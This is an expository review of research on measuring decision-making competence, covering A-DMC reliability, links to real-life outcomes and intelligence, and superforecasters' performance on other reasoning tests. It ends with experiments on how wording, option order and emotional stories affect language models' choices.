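The reliability of the framing component improved most. The youth version had five pairs of problems that tested different kinds of framing, such as choosing one of two ice-cream flavours and later rejecting one. The adult version has 14 pairs, which all contrast positive and negative wording. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the extra pairs alone would have raised reliability from 0.19–0.30 to 0.40–0.55. The rest of the improvement probably came from the six-point scale and the more uniform problems. A framing test with only a few yes-or-no questions is therefore likely to produce mostly noise.

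A single factor fitted the scores well in both the youth and adult versions, but it is closely tied to one component, applying decision rules. The factor explains 71% of the variation in that component (the square of its loading) but only 3% of the variation in under/overconfidence. Among these 30-year-olds, calibration had almost no correlation with resistance to framing (0.03) or resistance to sunk costs (0.05), so measuring only their calibration would have revealed very little about the rest of their decision-making. The connection was stronger at age 19, when the loading for under/overconfidence was 0.49, equivalent to 24% of the variation.

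Parker and colleagues calculated the reliability of the overall adult score, 0.81, from the reliabilities of its separate components, so it doesn't show that the components agree with one another. The average correlation between components was only 0.15. Treating them as six questions on one test, the usual formula gives an alpha of about 0.51.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the components are directly related. They gave a Chinese version of the battery to 339 adults and calculated the correlation between each pair of components while holding the other four constant. This removes correlations that exist only because both components are related to a third. They also set very small correlations to zero. Of the 15 possible correlations, 14 were positive. The strongest, at 0.37, was between resistance to framing and applying decision rules.

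Framing and sunk costs were the only two components not linked to each other, even though Parker and Fischhoff had meant both to measure the same skill, judging how much outcomes matter. Peng and colleagues suggest that giving up on a bad investment may take decisiveness, whereas framing involves emotion and ideas about fairness. Under/overconfidence was the hardest component to predict from the others, which together explained 18% of its variation, compared with 40% for applying decision rules.

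The average simple correlation between components was about 0.33 in China, higher than in the United States. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues deliberately recruited from very different communities, including one of university staff and one of resettled villagers. Wide differences in education would tend to raise or lower all six scores together.

Peng and colleagues doubt that one general ability explains the scores. Parker and colleagues accept that the evidence for one is modest, and describe two ways to understand the battery. Decision-making competence may be a real ability that affects all six scores, so they should correlate. Or it may be a name for a collection of useful skills, whose scores needn't correlate, just as a decathlete's shot put result needn't predict their 1,500 metres time. On the second view, the average can hide large differences between a person's skills,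 so the six separate scores are more informative.

### Scores and real-life outcomes

To find out whether the scores matter outside the laboratory, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff also wrote the Decision Outcome Inventory. It asks people which of 41 bad outcomes they have experienced in the past ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. For 35 of these, it first asks whether the outcome was possible, for example whether the person has taken a flight they could have missed. The simplest score is the percentage of possible bad outcomes a person has experienced, but the 2007 study gave more weight to the rarer ones. People with higher A-DMC scores did better on the inventory. The correlation was a modest 0.29, which means that A-DMC scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

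*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) examines each of the 41 outcomes separately, using the same 360 people. The table gives some examples, and its last column shows the factor by which the odds of each outcome change with a one-standard-deviation increase in A-DMC score, among people of the same age and socio-economic status. A figure below 1 means that the outcome is less likely at higher scores.

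| Outcome | Lower half of A-DMC scores | Upper half | Change in odds, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction from a rented home | 23.6% | 3.4% | × 0.28 |
| Quitting a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% | × 0.42 |
| Divorce | 26.2% | 9.3% | × 0.61 |
| Bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | × 0.92 |
| Paying rent or mortgage at least two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | × 0.99 |
| Over $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% | × 1.49 |

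On average, people in the lower half of A-DMC scores had experienced 32.3% of the bad outcomes that were possible for them, compared with 24.8% in the upper half. But poverty explains part of this gap. Scores were much lower among people of low socio-economic status, who may pay the rent late because they don't have the money. Controlling for age and status cut the standardised effect of the A-DMC on overall outcomes from 0.26 to 0.15. The effects on bankruptcy and late rent nearly disappeared, while the effect on eviction barely changed. However, controlling for status could also remove some of the effect of bad decisions, since they can make people poor.

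Eight outcomes were more common among people with higher scores, and large credit card debt remained more common among them after the controls. Perhaps lenders offer larger credit limits to people who handle money well, in which case a large debt may partly reflect good past decisions.

The inventory also relies on self-reports, and someone who has been evicted or jailed may prefer not to say so. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, also object that it ignores people's reasons and how they feel about the result. For example, a divorce may be the best decision somebody ever made. In their survey of 175 Swedish adults, people with better inventory scores reported fewer daily hassles (a correlation of −0.31) but were not significantly more satisfied with their lives (0.13). Parker and colleagues concede that some of these outcomes may be the best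 choice in a bad situation, and argue only that good decisions should lead to fewer bad outcomes on average.

Some evidence from the Pittsburgh project doesn't rely on self-reports. When the participants were about 14, their mothers answered questions about delinquent behaviour such as stealing and running away. These reports correlated at −0.33 with the youth score at 19, so the link between scores and real-life behaviour is unlikely to come only from what low scorers are willing to admit. The correlation fell to −0.14 after controlling for cognitive ability.

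### The same people at 19 and 30

Parker and colleagues later used the Pittsburgh project to compare 146 people's youth scores at 19 with their adult scores at 30. The correlation was 0.50, which is high for two different tests taken 11 years apart, and it fell to 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. People who did better than their peers at 19 tended to do so again at 30. The comparison doesn't show whether people became better decision-makers as they grew up, because the two versions have different questions.

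The components varied much more in stability. Applying decision rules was the most stable, at 0.55, followed by recognizing social norms at 0.29, resistance to sunk costs at 0.18 and resistance to framing at 0.17. Consistency in risk perception (0.07) and under/overconfidence (−0.03) showed no significant stability. With the decision-rules component excluded, the correlation between the overall scores was 0.35.

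Unreliable questions can explain the low correlation for framing, but not the one for calibration. The framing component had a reliability of about 0.2 at age 19 and 0.7 at age 30, and the standard correction for unreliability in both tests raises its correlation from 0.17 to about 0.45. Under/overconfidence, which measures calibration, was the most reliable component at both ages, but its correlation was roughly zero and stays there after the correction.

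The two components of the calibration score were quite stable. Across the 11 years, the percentage of correct answers correlated at 0.45 and average confidence at 0.54. People who knew more at 19 tended to know more at 30, and confident people tended to stay confident, but the size of the gap between confidence and knowledge didn't last. The statements had also changed, from subjects such as drugs and HIV to subjects such as health and money. A person can be overconfident about one subject and well calibrated on another, so a calibration score from one set of questions may poorly predict the score on another.

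### Is it just intelligence?

The most serious objection to the battery is that it may just measure intelligence. In Bruine de Bruin and colleagues' 2007 study, the overall score correlated at 0.61 with Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, and at 0.50 with a test of reading comprehension. The correlation with Raven's is about twice the overall score's correlation with the Decision Outcome Inventory.

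Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, reply that people with higher scores still reported better outcomes after the researchers controlled for Raven's matrices, reading comprehension, socio-economic status and demographics. Scores for applying decision rules are also more strongly related to intelligence than scores for resisting sunk costs. Older adults did worse than younger ones at applying decision rules, as their lower average scores on tests of abstract reasoning would suggest, but they were better at resisting sunk costs. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues think experience may teach people to worry less about losses.

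These are good reasons to think that some components measure more than intelligence. They are weaker reasons to trust the overall score, because applying decision rules, the component most closely related to intelligence, also dominates the general factor and was the most stable over 11 years. A tester who wanted to learn something an intelligence test wouldn't reveal might do better using only the sunk cost questions, if they were more reliable.

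The incremental validity in the Pittsburgh project was also small. Parker and colleagues compared the scores with measures of people's upbringing, thinking style and risky behaviour. After controlling for cognitive ability, they found that the adult score explained at most another 3% of the variation in any of these measures, and the youth score at most another 5%. Even these figures may be too high, because the participants took the cognitive tests at ages 9 to 13, and some of what the battery added might be intelligence they developed later.

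Controlling for reasoning ability arguably removes some of what the battery is supposed to measure, because reasoning ability is part of decision-making competence. Someone who can't follow a complicated rule for choosing a pension, for example, will make worse decisions about pensions. This is a fair defence of the battery as a description of how well people decide. But when a person's intelligence score is already available, another hour of testing seems to add only a little for most outcomes.

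### When the wording carries information

The framing component assumes that a good decision-maker would give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this follows only if the versions are "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker used. Logically equivalent versions don't always meet this condition.

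In the ground beef question, for example, most people don't know whether 80% lean is good, and they may take a hint from the label. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that describing beef as 80% lean can imply that beef is usually less lean, while describing it as 20% fat can imply that beef is usually less fatty.

Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that this beef is leaner or fattier than usual. She also knows that butchers write "80% lean" on 80% of the packets that are leaner than usual, but on only 40% of those that are fattier, and write "20% fat" on the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the beef is leaner than usual is:

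after "80% lean": 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

after "20% fat": 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

She should therefore rate the first packet more highly. Doing so would lower her A-DMC score, even though it makes the best use of the evidence.

The pesticide problem is less vulnerable because it gives the number of animals and the probabilities, and readers don't need to know what is normal for a pesticide. But a reader might still take "600 animals will be saved" to mean at least 600, which would make the sure option better than the gamble, and "600 animals will be lost" to mean at least 600, which would make the sure option worse.

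Parker and colleagues acknowledge the general point, noting that people rate a team more highly for a 60% success rate than for a 40% failure rate, perhaps because successful teams are conventionally described by their successes. Their data also partly support the component. People who did well on the rest of the battery changed their answers with the wording less than others did, whereas they should have done so more if it were a skill. Resistance to framing correlated at 0.35 with applying decision rules among the American 30-year-olds, and Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 in China.

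However, skilled test-takers may notice that they have seen the same problem before and repeat their answer. They might still respond to the wording in a shop, where they would see only one label. A tester could separate these explanations by showing each person only one version and telling them that a coin toss decided the wording. The wording would then carry no information about the beef, so any remaining difference between the two groups' ratings would be much harder to defend as good judgment.

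## Superforecasters on other tests, and whether judgment is one ability

If people who are good at one part of judgment are usually good at the others, a tester could measure forecasting and infer the rest. Testers may be tempted to do the same with AI systems, since the best systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these abilities go together in people by giving superforecasters a range of problems other than forecasting.

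### Testing superforecasters on other problems

Mellers and colleagues ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates, and 87 of its forecasters had also taken the first. Superforecasters had worked in teams, while regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. The undergraduates had no forecasting experience.

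One task used words for probability to test the "silver standards", consistency and discrimination. People read that an event, such as a North Korean missile launch, was "likely" or "almost impossible". They then gave the probability the phrase suggested to them, and the lowest and highest values it could plausibly mean. They counted as consistent if they interpreted a phrase similarly across events and gave narrow ranges, and as discriminating if they left a wide gap between "almost impossible" and "almost certain".

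Superforecasters left wider gaps and generally gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their average range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. But changing the event affected their interpretations about as much as everyone else's. A narrow range is also a debatable sign of good judgment, because people use words like "possible" in very different ways and someone who gives a wide range may know this.

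The other tasks tested coherence. In a spy game, players had to decide whether the Red Team or the Blue Team had sent a message, which used the "Alpha" cipher and a low frequency. They could look up two of four facts: how often each team used Alpha, and how often each team used a low frequency. The sensible choice is to look up the same feature for both teams, because learning that Red usually uses Alpha does little to identify the sender if Blue does too. Two of the six possible pairs match a feature across teams, so choosing at random would be right a third of the time.

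Another problem concerned a patient with an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of a rarer one. The doctor can run one test and will then treat whichever disease is more likely. Test A is positive for 90% of patients with the common disease and 20% of the others. Test B is positive for 90% of patients with the rarer disease and 10% of the others. The chance of choosing the right treatment is:

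with test A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88%

with test B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90%

Test A is tempting because it will probably confirm what the doctor already suspects. In a third problem, the right answer was to skip a scan because its result could not change the treatment.

The second survey had five problems that require Bayes' rule. In one, ten of every 1,000 engine parts are cracked. A screening device flags nine of the cracked parts and ten of the 990 sound ones, so the chance that a flagged part is cracked is 9/(9 + 10), or 47%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first survey's problems and on three of the five Bayesian ones.

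| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing useful evidence (spy game) | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the better medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Skipping the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Positive mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Positive HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did significantly better than both other groups on every Bayesian problem. In the spy game, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, although only the superforecasters did significantly better than random choice.

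Superforecasters who got a Bayesian problem wrong were usually as far from the right answer as other people who got it wrong. This suggests that more superforecasters knew Bayes' rule or thought to use it, rather than that they had a better feel for probability in general. More than half of the superforecasters still got the engine problem wrong.

### From several scores to one ability

To check whether the same people did well on everything, Mellers and colleagues then calculated the correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination in each survey. All six were positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20. They also combined each survey's measures into a single score. The first survey's score correlated with superforecaster status at 0.46, or 0.73 after the correction for unreliability. The second survey's score correlated at 0.60, or 0.84 after correction, though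 the paper's discussion gives the corrected figure as 0.82. The implied reliabilities are about 0.40 for the first score and (0.60/0.84)² ≈ 0.51 for the second.

Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had thought. The high corrected figures only weakly support this, because the correction assumes that the low reliability comes from noise. The reliability measure, Cronbach's alpha, is also low when each task precisely measures a different ability.

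Suppose two tests have no random error and correlate at 0.20. Their alpha is 2 × 0.20/(1 + 0.20), or 0.33. If their average correlates at 0.50 with superforecaster status, the correction raises that to 0.50/√0.33, or 0.87, even though there was no noise to remove. The correction adds more when the tests have less in common. Mellers and colleagues could have separated noise from real differences between the tasks by giving people the same tasks twice, because a precise test would produce stable scores even if it measured a separate ability.

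The correlations between the measures are better evidence for a single ability, but they are probably also too high. The consistency and discrimination scores came from the same task, so anyone who uses probability words unusually would get unusual scores on both. Without those two correlations, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the same as the average between A-DMC components among American 30-year-olds.

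Mixing very different groups also creates correlations. If two tasks are uncorrelated both among superforecasters and among everyone else, but superforecasters average one standard deviation higher on each, a sample with equal numbers from both groups will show a correlation of 0.20. The groups in the surveys differed in more than forecasting skill. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20.

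Superforecasters were the top 2% of their tournament but half of the first survey's sample, which inflates the correlation between test scores and forecasting skill. If the correlation were 0.20 among all forecasters, the biserial formula that Mellers and colleagues used would give about 0.30 in a sample drawn half from the top 2% and half from forecasters in general. The formula assumes that the yes-or-no label, superforecaster or not, divides a bell curve of skill, but skill doesn't follow a bell curve in a sample with so many people from the top end.

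Narrow samples have the opposite problem, because a correlation is hard to detect among people of similar skill. Mellers and colleagues suggest this is why most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. The strength of the relationship in the general population probably lies between the results from the two kinds of sample.

Neither survey tested framing, perspective-taking or deferral, so even a strong relationship would not have shown that a forecasting score measures all of judgment.

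### Tests of rational thinking

Intelligence might explain why some people do well on many of these tasks. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of college students by Weaver and Stewart, in which intelligence correlated at 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. These correlations are modest, and some psychologists think intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. Keith Stanovich and Richard West argue that rationality is distinct from intelligence and needs its own kind of test, according to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded their work. In their theory, intelligent people can still go wrong because they accept the first answer that comes to mind, never learned the relevant rules of probability, or hold beliefs that mislead them.

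The best-known test of the first kind of mistake is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. It originally had three short mathematical questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

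*Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* lists many other tasks related to scores on these questions, including choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and judging whether an argument is logical when its conclusion is hard to believe. Psychologists disagree about why such a short test predicts so much. It may measure willingness to question one's first answer, or it may mostly measure mathematical ability, since people also have to work out the right answer.

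Measures of actively open-minded thinking ask about attitudes instead of setting problems. People rate how much they agree, for example, that one should consider evidence against one's own beliefs. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) found that these ratings correlated only weakly, at about 0.10, with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. Forecasters' behavior was more strongly correlated with accuracy, at 0.32 for how often they updated their forecasts and 0.45 for how small their changes were. The ratings may be less informative because people don't know how open-minded they are, or because they guess which answers will look good.

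Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many such tests in the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), published in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests. Some test probabilistic or scientific reasoning, some use problems with tempting wrong answers, and others cover financial knowledge or belief in superstitions and conspiracy theories. One subtest covers framing and another covers calibration. Separate questionnaires cover attitudes such as open-mindedness.

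Mellers and colleagues note that Stanovich and West had earlier reported correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and measures of rational thinking. With correlations this low, rationality could be largely distinct from intelligence, but they are low partly because a short test of a single bias is noisy.

A short form of the CART uses 11 of the subtests and takes most people less than two hours, according to the book chapter *Associations among the Subtests*. *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary, gives the correlation between the short and full forms as 0.97. The short form leaves out both framing and calibration, so this high correlation means that those two subtests have little effect on the full test's total. A person with a high total could still be poor at either, so the correlation is not strong evidence that the whole test measures one ability.

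The correlation is also high partly because the full test includes all of the short form's questions. The same summary describes an even shorter version, made from only the probability and scientific reasoning subtests. It correlates at 0.88 with the full CART but at 0.79 with the subtests it doesn't contain. That is still a strong relationship, and this version helped predict scores on those subtests even when the analysis included cognitive ability and open-minded thinking. The CART's problems therefore seem to have something in common beyond what an intelligence test measures.

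### One factor or many

Factor studies of bias tasks reach different conclusions about whether judgment is one ability, depending on which tasks they include. In one sample of 299 people who took four cognitive bias tests, a general factor fitted the scores and predicted success at university even after accounting for intelligence. But in the A-DMC, the single factor mostly reflects one component, applying decision rules.

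A wider set of tests shows more clearly what the common factor might be. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people a battery that produced 20 scores, including three from the A-DMC. All but two of the 190 correlations between the scores were positive, and their average was 0.33. The table shows some of the scores, with averages calculated from the published correlations. The last column gives each score's correlation with a test of abstract reasoning similar to Raven's matrices.

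| Score | Average correlation with the other 19 | Correlation with matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect (comparing proportions) | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Applying decision rules (A-DMC) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Bayesian updating, harder version | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Consistency in risk perception (A-DMC) | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Resistance to framing (A-DMC) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
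| Calibration on general knowledge | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The scores that correlate most with the rest of the battery also correlate most with abstract reasoning. So whatever the tests share is probably close to reasoning ability, especially reasoning with numbers. Framing and calibration are much less closely related to this shared ability, and their correlation with each other is only 0.11.

Differences in reliability explain little of this. In the adult A-DMC sample, reliability was 0.62 for framing and 0.73 for applying decision rules. If the two differed only in noise, framing's average correlation would be about 0.39, but it was 0.23. Framing still correlated at 0.46 and 0.41 with the two versions of the Bayesian task, so it isn't entirely separate.

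Merkle and colleagues use a statistical model in which one number describes a person's ability on every test. They call this assumption "surely incorrect" but reasonably keep it because they want one number for predicting forecasting accuracy. The evidence favours testing framing separately, however, when the aim is to find out whether someone's advice stays steady as the wording changes.

### Short tests that identify good forecasters

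Merkle and colleagues wanted to find good forecasters without waiting months for events to happen. Their 170 participants took cognitive tests and forecast 15 quantities that change over time, in areas such as economics and politics. Participants' average score across the tests correlated with their forecasting accuracy at 0.70. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67, which means test scores accounted for about 45% of the variation in accuracy.

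Most of this came from six quick tests, which took 17 minutes of the battery's total of about 103 and gave a correlation of 0.61. The most useful was the test of denominator neglect. *Denominator Neglect* (Helmer, 2026) describes how people choose between lotteries of gold and silver coins and should pick the one with the higher proportion of gold. Many prefer nine gold coins in 100 to one in ten, although the chance of drawing gold is lower. This test takes two or three minutes, and on its own it correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5.

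Merkle and colleagues also simulated a procedure that chose each person's next test based on their earlier scores. It usually left the test of resistance to framing until near the end, because framing scores added little to the estimate of general ability. Merkle and colleagues point out that such a test might still measure a particular part of forecasting skill.

Correlations are much lower in real forecasting tournaments. Atanasov and Himmelstein report 0.14 to 0.28 for the Cognitive Reflection Test, and 0.27 for a combination of four intelligence-related tests. Several differences probably explain the gap. Tournament volunteers tend to be more alike than Merkle's first group, which was recruited on Facebook. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that a tournament open only to people with very high IQs would show little relationship between IQ and accuracy. Merkle and colleagues also combined more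 tests, and all their forecasting questions required numerical answers, which may draw on the same skills as the tests.

A forecaster's track record soon predicts accuracy better than any of these tests. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in another tournament. But once about 20 questions had been settled, people's past accuracy and activity predicted their later accuracy better than their intelligence, thinking style and knowledge did. Calibration alone is a weaker predictor than resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. When Atanasov and Himmelstein split each forecaster's questions into two sets, resolution on one set had a correlation of 0.57 with overall accuracy on the other, compared with only 0.36 for calibration.

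Himmelstein and other researchers have since built a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in accuracy. Some of that comes from using forecasts to predict other forecasts. The cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%, according to a Good Judgment Project participant who wrote about an earlier version under the same title. Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, so forecasting skill seems to include some specific abilities as well as a general one.

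The earlier version of the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The newer one has a similar limitation. Only two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that recruited only from the top quarter of scores would miss the other third.

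## Framing tests given to language models

In the test batteries given to people, resistance to framing correlated only weakly with most other tests of judgment, so researchers have to test directly whether a model's advice stays steady when the wording changes. They have done so since GPT-3, with results that seem to conflict. In some experiments a change of wording moves a model's choices by almost 80 percentage points, and in others it makes practically no difference.

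The early experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models before GPT-4. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviews a study by Binz and Schulz that found three of six human biases in GPT-3, including the framing effect. For *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues told GPT-3.5 about a medicine tested on 100 patients and asked how a doctor would rate it from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5 answered 5 in all 11 trials that mentioned the 70 patients who improved, and 4 in all 11 that mentioned the 30 who didn't. People's ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6.

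### Gain and loss wording

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* describes an experiment from November 2026 in which six models made 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk from a disease. The safe option saves 200 for certain, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same safe option as 400 people dying for certain. Both options leave 200 survivors on average, so neither choice is correct.

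There were four such scenarios, each in both wordings. In some runs, the model could read some of seven cards about matters such as cost and timing before choosing, with a limit of two, three or four cards. Each gap in the table shows how many percentage points more often a model played safe when the scenario described gains than when it described losses, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
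|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |

All six models followed the usual human pattern of playing safe when outcomes were described as gains and gambling when they were described as losses. The difference between the two wordings was mostly smaller when the models could read cards, but this doesn't show that more information made them less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the safe option under either wording. The prompts with cards also had a different format.

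The researchers also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. When students had read at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. These results aren't enough to conclude that people are less susceptible to framing than models, because the students' test had a flaw that the models' test avoided. The gain scenarios always came first, and they concerned a disease and a reserve fund, while the loss scenarios concerned a storm and a wildfire. The students may have been responding to the subject matter or getting tired.

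*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The models fell into two groups. Conversational models, which answer directly, were highly sensitive to whether the payoffs were gains or losses. Reasoning models were not, and they resembled people more closely than the conversational models did. Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was probably the main cause of the difference between the groups.

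The scoring makes this result harder to interpret. A model counts as consistent if it chooses an option as often under gains as it rejects that option under losses. Someone who always maximises the expected payoff would count as consistent, because the option with the largest expected gain becomes the one with the largest expected loss. But someone who preferred the less risky option both times would count as inconsistent, even though their attitude to risk hadn't changed. The result may therefore show that reasoning models calculate expected payoffs, rather than that they ignore wording.

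The leading reasoning models behaved almost exactly like expected-payoff maximisers, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, compared with only 0.14 for people. Maximising the average payoff isn't always wise, as Emil's ruinous bets on a favourable game showed. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

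Reasoning models did change their answers in the advice scenarios that Zhang and colleagues used, which offer no payoff to calculate. GPT-5 changed 33.4% of its recommendations with the wording, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 32.6%. The other five models ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. On a five-point scale, the loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points when it was 80%.

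Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on three models. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and disregard the positive or negative phrasing cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Rewriting each question to state both probabilities cut it to 6.7%, but the rewriting makes the two versions identical, so this result doesn't show that the models became less susceptible to framing. The rewriting could still be useful in a medical chatbot.

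### Random variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester who asks a question once in each wording may mistake random variation for framing. Suppose a model rates its preference between two options on the A-DMC's six-point scale. Its ratings differ by 0.4 points on average when the tester repeats an item in the same wording, and by 0.5 points when the tester changes the wording. Only the extra 0.1 can be attributed to framing. The model would score 4.5 out of 5 under the A-DMC's scoring rule, but it would score only 4.6 if the wording never changed.

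The extra 0.1 is how much framing adds to the average gap, which is not the same as how far it moves the answers. Random variation sometimes cancels out the effect of the wording, so the two don't simply add together. Their squares do, if the random variation is independent of the wording. If 0.4 and 0.5 are root-mean-square gaps (the square root of the average squared gap), the typical shift due to wording is:

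√(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 points

A noisy test can make a steady model look susceptible to framing, or make a real effect look trivial. Asking each item several times in each wording and comparing the averages addresses both problems, because random variation tends to cancel out while a consistent effect of the wording remains.

In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, answers disagreed 34.3% of the time across wordings and 7.1% of the time within a wording, a difference of about 27 percentage points attributable to framing. Suri and colleagues got 11 identical answers to each wording, so the full one-point difference came from the prompts. However, they tested only one pair of prompts, and repeating a prompt can't show whether a different pair would have had the same effect.

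### Option order and format

Models may also respond to features of a prompt unrelated to gains and losses, such as the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If a tester lists the safe option first in the gain version and second in the loss version, the model will appear to have a framing gap of 100 points. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the order of the options strongly influenced conversational models but hardly affected reasoning models. Testers can avoid the problem by randomising the order, as in the November 2026 experiment, or by using every order equally often.

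*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes this position bias from selection bias, a preference for particular labels such as "A" or "B". Labels can have a large effect. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' choices in moral dilemmas. The paper concludes that earlier findings about the moral views of language models don't hold up.

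Labels contain no information about the outcomes, so sensitivity to them is harder to defend than sensitivity to gain or loss wording, where the speaker's choice of words can be a hint. The two also need different fixes, because stating both probabilities does not correct a model's tendency to choose the option labeled A.

Even careful paraphrases can change the size of a framing effect. In the November 2026 experiment, each model's no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points across three versions of the same scenarios. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that rankings can change too. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (22.8% against 32.6%). When they rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style, Claude changed its recommendation more often (32.0% against 14.1%). The smaller set of scenarios may explain some of the reversal,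 but a single set of prompts is a poor basis for judging which model is steadier.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether a moving story could lead a model to break a rule. In one of their nine cases, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the prompt added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and another added a neutral passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. The other cases concerned loans, appeals against university grades and priority in an emergency department.

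Across 16,564 responses from eight models, the stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins express this as a Cohen's h of 0.003. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

An h of 0.3 is roughly the difference between approving 65% of applications and approving 50%, while an h of 0.003 is roughly the difference between 50.15% and 50%. Chun and Elkins compare their result with values of 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of people, including jurors who had been told to disregard inadmissible evidence. None of those people judged these nine cases, so the claim that models are about 100 times less susceptible is only a rough guide.

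When Chun and Elkins matched individual responses with and without the emotional story, the decision differed in only 2.9% of pairs. About 45% of these differences favoured the applicant and 55% went against the applicant, which looks like random variation.

A result of almost zero would mean little if the models never changed their decisions, so Chun and Elkins also changed relevant facts, for example by raising the applicant's credit score to 700. The models responded correctly 82.2% of the time overall, and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases. But in two of the three grade appeals they responded correctly only 44% and 55% of the time, so the story's lack of effect in those two cases is weaker evidence that the models can resist an emotional appeal.

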